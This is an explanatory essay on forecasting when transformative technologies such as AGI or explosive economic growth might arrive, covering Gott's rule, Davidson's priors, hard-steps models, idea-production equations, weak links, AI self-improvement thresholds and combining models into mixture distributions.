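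Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). His usual version gives a 95% range for remaining life, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. The rule also gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least Y times its present age again, so it has an even chance of lasting as long again and a one in ten chance of lasting nine times as long again. The distribution has such a long tail that the average remaining life is infinite, so only the median is useful.

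The *Lindy effect* is a popular name for much the same pattern. For things that don't wear out, such as books or ideas, expected remaining life grows with age. For a technology that nobody has managed to build, the relevant age is how long it has gone unbuilt. After 70 years without success, the scale-free rule gives a median further wait of 70 years.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, shows that Gott's argument needs a prior that Gott did not state at first. The prior must treat every doubling of the total duration as equally likely, so that a duration of one to two years is as probable as one of 100 to 200. This prior is the same whether time is measured in days or centuries, which is why the rule is called scale-free. Caves also disputes the assumption about random timing. He argues that learning something is 70 years old rules out total durations shorter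 than that but doesn't change the relative odds of the longer ones.

His examples show that the rule does badly when the timescale is known. It gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. If a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and 20 minutes have already passed, the rule gives him a two in three chance of having at least ten more minutes, although he knows he has exactly ten. Davidson adds that nobody should expect a month-old building to be knocked down in another month.

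Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defends his rule by testing it on the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. The 95% range for their remaining time in power was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided. That is very close to 95%, but the top of the range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so the range can be right without being of much use. The rule can also be right for 95% of a group and still give a poor estimate for any member we know more about. For Bill Clinton, who was 127 days into his presidency and would serve another 2,795, it gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days. Using the record of earlier presidents narrowed this to 72 to 4,295, and adding election rules and the risks of death and removal narrowed it to 226 to 2,796.

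Gott accepts that data of this kind can give narrower ranges, and that nobody should apply his rule at a wedding, because guests are there to see the marriage begin. Forecasters may instead be near the end of the period they are estimating, because people tend to ask when a technology will arrive once it seems close. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, points out that if the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within the last doubling. Someone asking today would then be closer to AGI than Gott's rule suggests. This argument doesn't help if the interest is a fad, since a fad can also double several times before it collapses.

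### Choosing the clock

The formula treats every trial alike, but a trial need not be a year. After 70 years without success, the scale-free rule gives a 20/(70 + 20), or 22%, chance of success in the next 20 years. Suppose instead that each unit of effort is a trial, and that effort starts at one unit in the first year and grows by 5% a year throughout. The field has then done 589 units of work so far and will do another 1,006 over the next 20 years, so the same rule gives 1,006/(589 + 1,006), or 63%.

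If the estimate is based on calendar time, the yearly chance falls as the wait gets longer. Basing it on total effort instead keeps the yearly chance near 5% for as long as effort grows at 5% a year, because each year adds about the same fraction to the total. This second method also requires a forecast of effort. If effort stayed at its current level, the 20-year chance would be about 50%, and if people gave up entirely, it would be zero.

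The forecaster should define a trial so that each one could plausibly have the same chance of success. Counting a fixed amount of effort as one trial is doubtful for research, because later discoveries often need more work than earlier ones. Davidson counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, so going from 100 to 101 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 10,100. If the total grows exponentially at a steady rate, every year has the same number of trials, and faster growth produces more.

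He assumed the calendar results would hold if research effort grew 4.3% a year, its average rate in the United States. He put the growth of AI research at about 11%, so he counted each calendar year as about two and a half years. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With b at 299, the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar figure. When he counted increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system, his central estimate was 15%.

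The unit used to measure time matters even more for forecasts of how long the human species will last. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* explains a version of Gott's argument that counts births. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and at 132 million births a year the 50% range for the time left is 295 to 2,659 years. Applying the same rule to calendar years gives a 200,000-year-old species a 50% range of about 67,000 to 600,000 more years, which doesn't overlap with the first range.

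The birth clock also depends on fertility. Naudé calculates a median of about 870 more years at today's rate of births. If population falls to 2.9 billion by 2200 and then stabilises, the median becomes roughly 3,500 years. Anyone who uses this clock has to assume a level at which births will stop falling, because the theory of the demographic transition doesn't include one.

### Start dates and small reference classes

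The count also needs a starting point. For AGI, Davidson considered 1956, 2000 (roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable), and 1650, when philosophers were starting to represent reasoning with symbols. He also considered 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. The table gives the chance of success in the 20 years from 2026.

| Start | Years waited | Scale-free rule | First-year probability of 1/300 |
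|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26 | 43% | 5.8% |
| 1956 | 70 | 22% | 5.1% |
| 1650 | 376 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| 5000 BC | 7,025 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Moving the start date from 2000 back to 1650 cuts the scale-free rule's estimate from 43% to 5%, but only halves the estimate in the other column. A forecaster who has a view about the problem's difficulty is therefore less affected by disagreement over when the effort began, except at the earliest start date. That date is a problem because using it means counting a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as about 220 modern years instead of nearly 7,000. With that correction, the last figure in the table rises from 0.3% to 3.3%.

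For the largest transitions, the reference class may contain only two cases, farming and industry. Two transitions in 12,000 years average one every 6,000 years. But even if transitions arrived at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from one every 50,000 years to one every 1,700. With a third case, such as the growth mode Hanson assigns to hunting, the highest rate in the interval would still be 14 times the lowest.

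The choice between measuring time in calendar years and in technological progress adds more uncertainty. Davidson also counted two transformative events, but he assumed that the chance of another in a given year was proportional to that year's technological progress. This gave him an upper limit of 1 in 130 a year in modern conditions, 46 times the calendar average. People also picked farming and industry as examples because of how much they turned out to matter, so the reference class may leave out developments that looked equally promising and led nowhere. With so few cases, a forecaster can reasonably avoid assuming that a third revolution is impossible or due soon, but she can't narrow down the date much further.

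### Several unlikely steps in a row

Laplace's rule and its relatives make success most likely in the first year, which is odd for anything that has to be built in stages. Under the *hard-steps model*, success becomes more likely in later years. As Naudé recounts, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed the model in 1983 to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the period when Earth can support it. It assumes that several steps must happen in order and that each would usually take much longer than the time available.

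Suppose there are two steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year. Over a century, each has about a 1% chance of happening, and the chance that both happen in the right order is about half of 1% of 1%, or 1 in 20,000. Doubling the time quadruples this chance. With k steps, the chance of finishing by time t is proportional to t^k, as long as that chance is small.

If six hard steps all happen before a deadline, there is a 50% chance that the last one falls in the final 11% of the available time. The steps also tend to be evenly spaced in the cases that succeed, even if one is a hundred times harder than another, because a case where the hardest step took its usual time would have missed the deadline. So we can learn almost nothing about how hard each past step was from the spacing between them.

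Naudé applies the model to the Industrial Revolution. He identifies at least six preconditions, including a large population, accumulated knowledge, suitable institutions and cheap energy, and treats them as six hard steps completed around 1700. Since hard steps tend to be completed late, he concludes that humanity is near the end of its time.

His own data don't support the number six. When he fits the power law to standard estimates of world output between the years 1 and 1700, the exponent is 0.6, which he rounds to one step. He then assumes that six is correct and reconstructs output to match. Even a good fit would be hard to interpret, because the formula describes the probability of finishing a sequence and world output is not a probability. The proposed steps also aren't clearly independent or in order. One of them is the demographic transition, but births in most of Europe began to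 fall long after 1700.

The inference about the end of humanity also lacks an independent deadline. Carter's argument uses a separate estimate that Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years. Naudé has no such deadline for an industrial revolution, and he can't derive one from the revolution's date without assuming that it came late. Carter's argument is also disputed. Mills and colleagues, whom Naudé cites, argue that Earth became suitable for humans only recently, which would explain our late arrival without a series of improbable steps.

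Assuming that a technology must be developed in stages makes early success less likely. Davidson tested a sequence of ten steps, adjusted so that the chance of AGI within the first 100 years was the same as in the one-step model. The yearly chance started much lower and overtook the one-step model's after about 50 years, and from then on the two were within a factor of about two. They were this close because the ten-step calculation used only the fact that the sequence was unfinished, so just one step might remain. Knowing that seven steps remained would change the forecast far more than knowing that the sequence had ten steps in total.

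### When to switch to a model of the mechanism

When forecasters know what remains to be done, they usually have reason to stop relying on the time already waited. Davidson's example is the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers can measure that number and how fast it has risen, so they can estimate when it will pass a threshold without a prior based on past failures. Early signs of a large settlement on Mars would be visible long in advance, so such a prior would at most help forecast when those signs will appear.

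The formula also works poorly for deadlines. If a forecaster is 90% sure that something will happen within 20 years, she has to set b to about 2.2, which implies a 50% chance that it happens within about 2.2 years. She would do better to spread the probability over the 20 years directly.

Another reason to switch is that the prior doesn't account for recent progress in AI. Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. That calculation measures time in calendar years, so a year in which AI systems learn to do many new tasks counts the same as a year in which they learn nothing. This was acceptable for a starting estimate, but a forecaster who still relied on it would be ignoring most of what has happened in the field since he wrote.

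The scale-free rule can give a very different estimate from one based on more detailed evidence. World population has grown more or less continuously since the Black Death, nearly 700 years ago, so the rule gives about a 10% chance that growth will end by 2100. The UN puts the chance at 80% because its demographers work from the number of women alive and how many children they are having.

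## Modelling the mechanism and its bottlenecks

Technology forecasters have a rough equation for how research produces ideas, though nothing they have is as reliable as a demographer's figures for women and births. They can use the equation to work out which dates follow from which assumptions, and which assumptions matter most.

### From an equation to a range of dates

The idea-production equation is:

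new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, or the level of technology, R is the research input (for example, the number of scientists) and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how the number of new ideas grows as more people do research at once. Twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas if λ is 1, but only 1.41 times as many if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work, as Bell and Gray did with the telephone. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people have already found the easy ones.

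Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, c × R^λ × A^(φ−1). Suppose research input rises in proportion to technology, as it might if machines did the research and better technology meant more machines. Then A can replace R, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ+φ−1).

Everything now depends on whether λ+φ is below, equal to or above 1. Below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves, so progress never stops but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, it is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If e is the amount by which λ+φ exceeds 1, each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, and adding up all the doublings gives:

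years until infinity = length of the first doubling / (1 − 2^(−e))

In the table, the first doubling always takes 20 years.

| λ+φ | Years for the second doubling | Size after 40 years | Year the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Infinite | 40 |
| 1.5 | 14.1 | 5.8 | 68 |
| 1.1 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 299 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.0 | Never |
| 0.9 | 21.4 | 3.8 | Never |

Technology grows in every row, so a forecaster who is sure only of the direction can't choose between them. Forty years of data would hardly help distinguish the last three rows, whose sizes differ by about a tenth. Roodman's fit to world output, with a scale effect of 0.55, is close to the second row.

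Suppose a forecaster thinks the five rows are equally likely. She gives a 40% chance that the formula diverges by year 68 and a 60% chance that it diverges by year 299, so her median is year 299. If she moves ten percentage points from the last two rows to the first two, the chance by year 68 rises only to 50%, but her median falls by about 230 years, to year 68. When a mechanism may lie near the boundary between regimes, the probability of arrival by a fixed date is a much steadier summary than the median.

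### Research productivity

Research input need not rise exactly in proportion to technology. If each doubling of technology multiplies research input by 2^k, growth speeds up when kλ + φ is more than 1. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as:

k × λ/(1−φ) > 1

Economists call λ/(1−φ) the return to research, and they can estimate it without knowing λ or φ separately. Technology grows at a steady rate only if R^λ × A^(φ−1) stays constant, which requires research input to grow (1−φ)/λ times as fast as technology. Under steady growth, the return to research therefore equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input.

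The best-known estimates come from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep up steady growth, according to the summary of the evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from Bloom's work, which makes the return to research one-third. At those values, doubling the level of technology cuts each researcher's contribution to the growth rate to one-eighth of its previous value.

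Growth can still speed up despite this, because the equation requires only that k be greater than 3. Roodman makes a similar point about his own model, in which output accelerates even while the returns to investment in technology fall. A richer economy spends more on research, and the extra spending can outweigh the extra difficulty.

For AI, newer estimates suggest a higher return. Cunningham and colleagues use *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. It roughly tripled each year in the estimate they use, and research staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. That puts the return to research at about 1, three times the figure for the whole economy. Both estimates are rough, and the AI estimate comes from only a few years of data.

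Even a perfect estimate of the return to research would not determine the date. If k is 1 and technology has grown 1.25 times as fast as research input, the return is 1.25, which is consistent with a λ of 1 and a φ of 0.2, or a λ of 0.25 and a φ of 0.8. Both pairs imply an eventual explosion. If technology initially grows by 10% a year, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(e × 0.1) years, which is 50 years for the first pair and 200 for the second.

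The difference comes from how well researchers can work in parallel. If AI suddenly supplied a hundred times as much research effort, discoveries would come a hundred times as fast with a λ of 1, but only about three times as fast with a λ of 0.25. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how economists usually infer from past growth whether fully automating AI research would lead to an explosion, and warns that limits on parallel work could delay one.

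### Weak links

The idea-production equation treats research as one activity, but research and most other work consist of many tasks that depend on one another. Suppose a worker spends an hour drafting each report and an hour checking it. If a machine drafts ten times as fast, a report takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, and she finishes 1.8 times as many. Even if drafting becomes instant, she finishes only twice as many as she did without the machine, because each report still takes an hour to check.

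Economists can write the same relationship as a harmonic mean of the two tasks, x and y:

output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

If both tasks start at 100, output is 100. As x goes to infinity, output approaches 200, and only improvements in y can raise it further. A 10% improvement in checking adds less than 5% to output at the start, but the full 10% once drafting takes no time.

Jones and Tonetti call tasks like checking *weak links*. In their model, making a group of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by:

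(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the group's share of total costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the reports example, s and σ are both one-half, so output doubles. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with σ still at one-half, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%.

The result depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if machines did half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. They think of this as roughly the cognitive half. GDP would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5. It would more than triple if σ is 0.75 and become infinite if σ is 1.

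They set σ at 0.3, mainly because economists estimate that labour and capital substitute for each other with an elasticity of about 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model σ can't exceed that elasticity. They also point out that the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen. This is good evidence that tasks have been hard to substitute so far, but weaker evidence about a change that makes a third of all work almost free, which is far outside the data.

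Automation matters even when weak links limit its effect. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and businesses gained by moving more tasks to machines. But nobody has a record of when machines took over each task, so the economists asked ChatGPT to estimate it. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

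### One direction and three end states

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In one version, machines improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% in 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks will always need people. This version starts with growth at about twice the actual rate, which is a reason to treat it as an extreme case.

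The model's end state depends on how many tasks machines eventually do. If they do every task, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for a long time and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at those tasks. In a third case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

In the slower version, these three futures look the same for 75 years. Economists could watch growth rise as predicted throughout that time and still not know whether it would end in an explosion or near-stagnation.

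The third case also shows how sensitive the outcome can be to small errors. In the slower version, Jones and Tonetti set the product k × λ/(1−φ) at 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. With the population growing by 1% a year, growth then very slowly approaches a steady 19% a year. At 0.90 it would settle at 9%, and above 1 it would explode.

The calculation relies on a long-run capital share of 36%, the part of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. But the formula and constants in the March draft give 41%. That small difference raises the product to about 1.1, which is over the threshold, so the same economy eventually explodes. Either the share or one of the constants must be wrong, and the draft warns that its numbers may change.

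### The case for explosive growth

*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. Davidson combines growth theory with the demographic transition to reconcile ten thousand years of accelerating growth with about 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the richest countries.

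For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children, because extra income no longer produced extra researchers. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more machines, and if those machines can do research, extra income again produces extra researchers. In the notation used above, AI would raise k.

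*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. The simulation assumes this automation, so a forecaster who wants a date still has to estimate when, if ever, the automation will happen.

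Research may not be the most important thing to automate. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed this literature, find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically by itself, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task, so the two camps disagree mostly about how long it will take to automate the last tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues argue, in effect, that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on Jones and Tonetti's paper, also attributes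 most of the wider disagreement to weak links.

Jones also differs from the investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) on the speed of automation. According to the post, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Both expect growth to rise, and the gap between 13% and 30% comes largely from an assumption about the timing of automation that neither the long-run record nor the theory can settle.

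These models omit several obstacles. Governments might restrict AI, people might insist on human teachers or judges, and land and energy are hard to expand quickly. A forecaster who ignores these obstacles will tend to predict an explosion too early or give it too high a probability.

She should also check that a bottleneck applies to the outcome she is forecasting. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. So a model in which bottlenecks delay a growth explosion until 2060 is no reason to expect AI-assisted attacks on banks to take as long.

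### Whether AI research feeds on itself strongly enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already improving AI research enough for progress to speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it requires:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

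Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The product of the two responses corresponds to k. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They put the return to research at 1 and the last response at about 6.5. The middle response must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

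Nobody has measured that response directly, so they make a rough estimate from the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

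The true figure could easily be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and the survey covered people's tasks, which are only part of research. But they also think the response is rising, and an average over 16 points would hide any recent increase.

The threshold is less certain than the comparison of 9% with 15% makes it look, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of that rate. The next table repeats their calculation with some of the other estimates, changing nothing else.

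| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% a point is enough, which reverses the conclusion. Research input may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. So the calculation gives some reason to think the feedback was still too weak, but not enough to be confident.

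Putting the three calculations in the same terms makes it easier to see where they differ.

| Calculation | Return to research | k needed for acceleration | k estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as in all US business | 1/3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as in the computer industry | 1/3 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, AI research | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

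The last row leaves out the economic loop, in which revenue from AI products pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to be slower, but including it would raise the estimate.

Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI helps improve only one. Making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Growth would surge until the other process became the bottleneck. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

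AI progress might also speed up in only a narrow range of work. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI may improve rapidly at such tasks and much more slowly at tasks where good work is hard to tell from bad. AI research might then accelerate for some time without much effect on the wider economy.

Two of the paper's authors weigh these obstacles in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note for their employer, METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI. They do not find the evidence for any one obstacle overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

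Forecasters can't tell whether AI has crossed the threshold just by watching how fast it improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a similar threshold, which a system can cross before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for example because companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips. Forecasters would learn more by measuring the parts of the feedback, especially how much each new model adds to research.

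### Several routes to one outcome

An obstacle on one route matters less if there are other routes. Suppose a technology could arrive by any of three routes, each with a 20% chance of working by 2060. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the chance that at least one works is 49%. If they all depend on the same discovery, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is only 20%.

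Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three routes require computing to keep getting cheaper, which has a 50% chance. If it does, each route has an independent 40% chance of succeeding, and otherwise none can work. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. A forecaster can often find the dependence by asking what single piece of bad news would make her lower all three estimates.

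Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops that could sustain accelerating progress once AI can do AI research. AI could write better software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. The paper estimates the chance that each loop would be enough by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip factories. It concludes that acceleration is even more likely when all three can contribute.

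The chance that at least one loop would be enough by itself is about 97% if the loops are independent, and 80% if the weaker loops can succeed only where the strongest does. The true figure is probably nearer 80%, since all three loops depend on how useful AI turns out to be in practice. Neither figure includes the chance that two loops that each fall short would be strong enough together.

Different feedback loops may also run at different speeds. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the software loop, in which better algorithms drive the acceleration, could take a few months, while other loops could take five to 20 years. Someone who lowers her probability for the software loop should therefore move some of it to later dates rather than all of it to "never".

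Additional routes bring the expected date forward even when none of them is likely to succeed in any given year. If each route has an independent 1% chance of succeeding each year, the median wait for the first success is 69 years with one route and 23 years with three.

### Chains of steps

Treating related routes as independent makes an outcome look too likely. Treating related steps as independent can make it look too unlikely. Explosive growth through AI might require five things in order:

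1. AI can do nearly all AI research.
2. The feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration.
3. The acceleration lasts until AI can do most other work.
4. Machines take over the remaining weak links.
5. Governments and the public allow it.

A forecaster who gives each step 80% may think she is being generous, but multiplying the five gives only 33%.

A forecaster who gives each of five steps an 80% chance can multiply those figures only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. People often estimate each step based on what is true today instead. If AI can already do nearly all AI research, it is more capable than she could assume today, so the next steps should look easier to her. If the chances are 80% for the first step, 90% for the second and 95% for each of the last three, the product is 62%, compared with 33% if every step is 80%.

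Earlier success can also make a later step less likely. If rapid automation put many people out of work, the public might resist it much more strongly than it does now. Lowering the fifth step from 95% to 50% brings the product down to 32%, almost the same as the first answer but for a different reason. The forecaster has to imagine a world where steps one to four have happened and ask what people would do in it.

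Long chains need another check, because almost any outcome looks unlikely when divided into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give only an 11% chance of completing the chain. Some steps may also be unnecessary. In a chain of five steps at 80% each, if people could work around half of the failures at each step, the chance of getting past each step would rise to 90%, and the chance of completing the chain would rise from 33% to 59%.

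To turn a chain of steps into dates, the forecaster has to combine the times the steps take. Suppose all five steps will succeed and each takes five years on average, with a constant chance of finishing each year. The whole chain then takes an average of 25 years if each step must wait for the one before, but about 11 if people can work on all five at once.

The range of dates depends on whether the same causes delay several steps. If the delays are independent, a slow step often offsets a quick one, and the standard deviation of the total for the 25-year chain is about 11 years. If one cause, such as a shortage of computing power, stretches or shortens all five steps together, the average is still 25 years but the standard deviation is also 25. When delays share a cause in this way, a forecaster who assumes independence will give a range that is much too narrow, even after estimating each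 step carefully.

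## Combining models and experts into one distribution

A forecaster who has fitted a curve, set a prior and modelled a mechanism will usually get conflicting forecasts. Roodman's curve puts an economic explosion around 2047, while in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation income per person is growing by only 2.5% a year in 2075. She can combine the models into one timing distribution, with some probability set aside in case all of them are wrong. Using only the model she likes best would ignore the chance that another one is right.

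### Building a mixture

The forecaster first chooses a single event, because forecasts of different events can't be combined. She then lists the relevant models and gives each a weight equal to her probability that it is the right one to use. For any date, the combined probability is the weighted average of the models' probabilities for that date. The result is called a *mixture distribution*.

The event in this example is the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The third row uses Davidson's formula with a first-year probability of 1/300 and a 10% probability, as of 1956, that the event never happens. All the other numbers are invented.

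| Model | Weight | By end of 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up | 35% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 1% |
| Bottlenecks slow progress | 35% | 5% | 35% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
| Prior from past failures | 10% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| None of these | 20% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| Mixture | 100% | 28% | 49% | 69% | 79% | 9% |

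The mixture reaches 50% in late 2041, assuming an even spread of probability between the listed dates. Averaging the four medians with the same weights would give about 2093, because the third row's median is nearly five hundred years away. Forecasters should therefore not average medians. A mixture can also have a shape that none of its parts has. This one has a high chance of arrival in the first five years, then a much lower yearly chance for decades.

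The weights are the weakest part of the calculation, so it helps to test how much the result depends on them. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the first model to the second lowers the chance of a transition by 2030 from 28% to 22% and delays the median date by four to five years.

The "none of these" row also needs a distribution, and it should be broad. The blogger Scott Alexander leaves room for something similar in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He reserves part of the remaining 25% for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and part for the views of informed people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

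Combining many models gives little protection against an error in an input they share. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast AI progress by estimating how much computing power it would take to train a system as capable as a person. She made five guesses, based on comparisons such as the computing capacity of the brain, and took a weighted average. But she used the same forecasts of growth in computing and algorithms with all five, so an error in those forecasts would move every date in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that her guesses have held up well but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. If so, the error is probably in the shared forecasts, and changing the weights on the five guesses could not have corrected it.

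### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the last step, setting weight aside for error. They were writing about disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance of the disaster given that the report's argument is sound. A reader wants the chance of the disaster itself, P(X), which is:

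P(X) = P(X | model right) × P(model right) + P(X | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

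Most arguments have more than a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. They distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be sound but the model too narrow, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Finally, the calculation may contain a slip. Growth forecasters have made slips too, including von Foerster's misprinted doubling time and the mismatched constants in Jones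 and Tonetti's draft.

Roodman's model is wrong if taken literally, because output can't become infinite, so the forecaster has to define "right" before applying the formula. Ord and colleagues ask only that a model be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Here the question could be whether world output ever grows by more than 30% a year. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that growth will keep feeding on itself as the theory requires, a 30% chance that, if it does, one equation fitted to world output describes it well enough, and a 95% chance that the calculations are correct. The product is about 11%, so 10% trust in the model is not especially harsh.

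Roodman's model puts the probability that output never explodes at about 10^-69. With 10% trust in it, the forecaster's own probability is:

0.1 × 10^-69 + 0.9 × P(no explosion | model wrong)

The first term is negligible. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that an explosion never happens when the model is wrong, her answer is 45%. A 20% chance gives 18%, and a 90% chance gives 81%. Replacing 10^-69 with one in a thousand would change these answers by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so she should spend her time on the 90% probability that the model is wrong and what would happen in that case.

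The same formula works for dates. The model gives a 50% chance of an explosion by 2047. If she thinks the chance is 10% when the model is wrong, her overall figure is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10%, or 14%.

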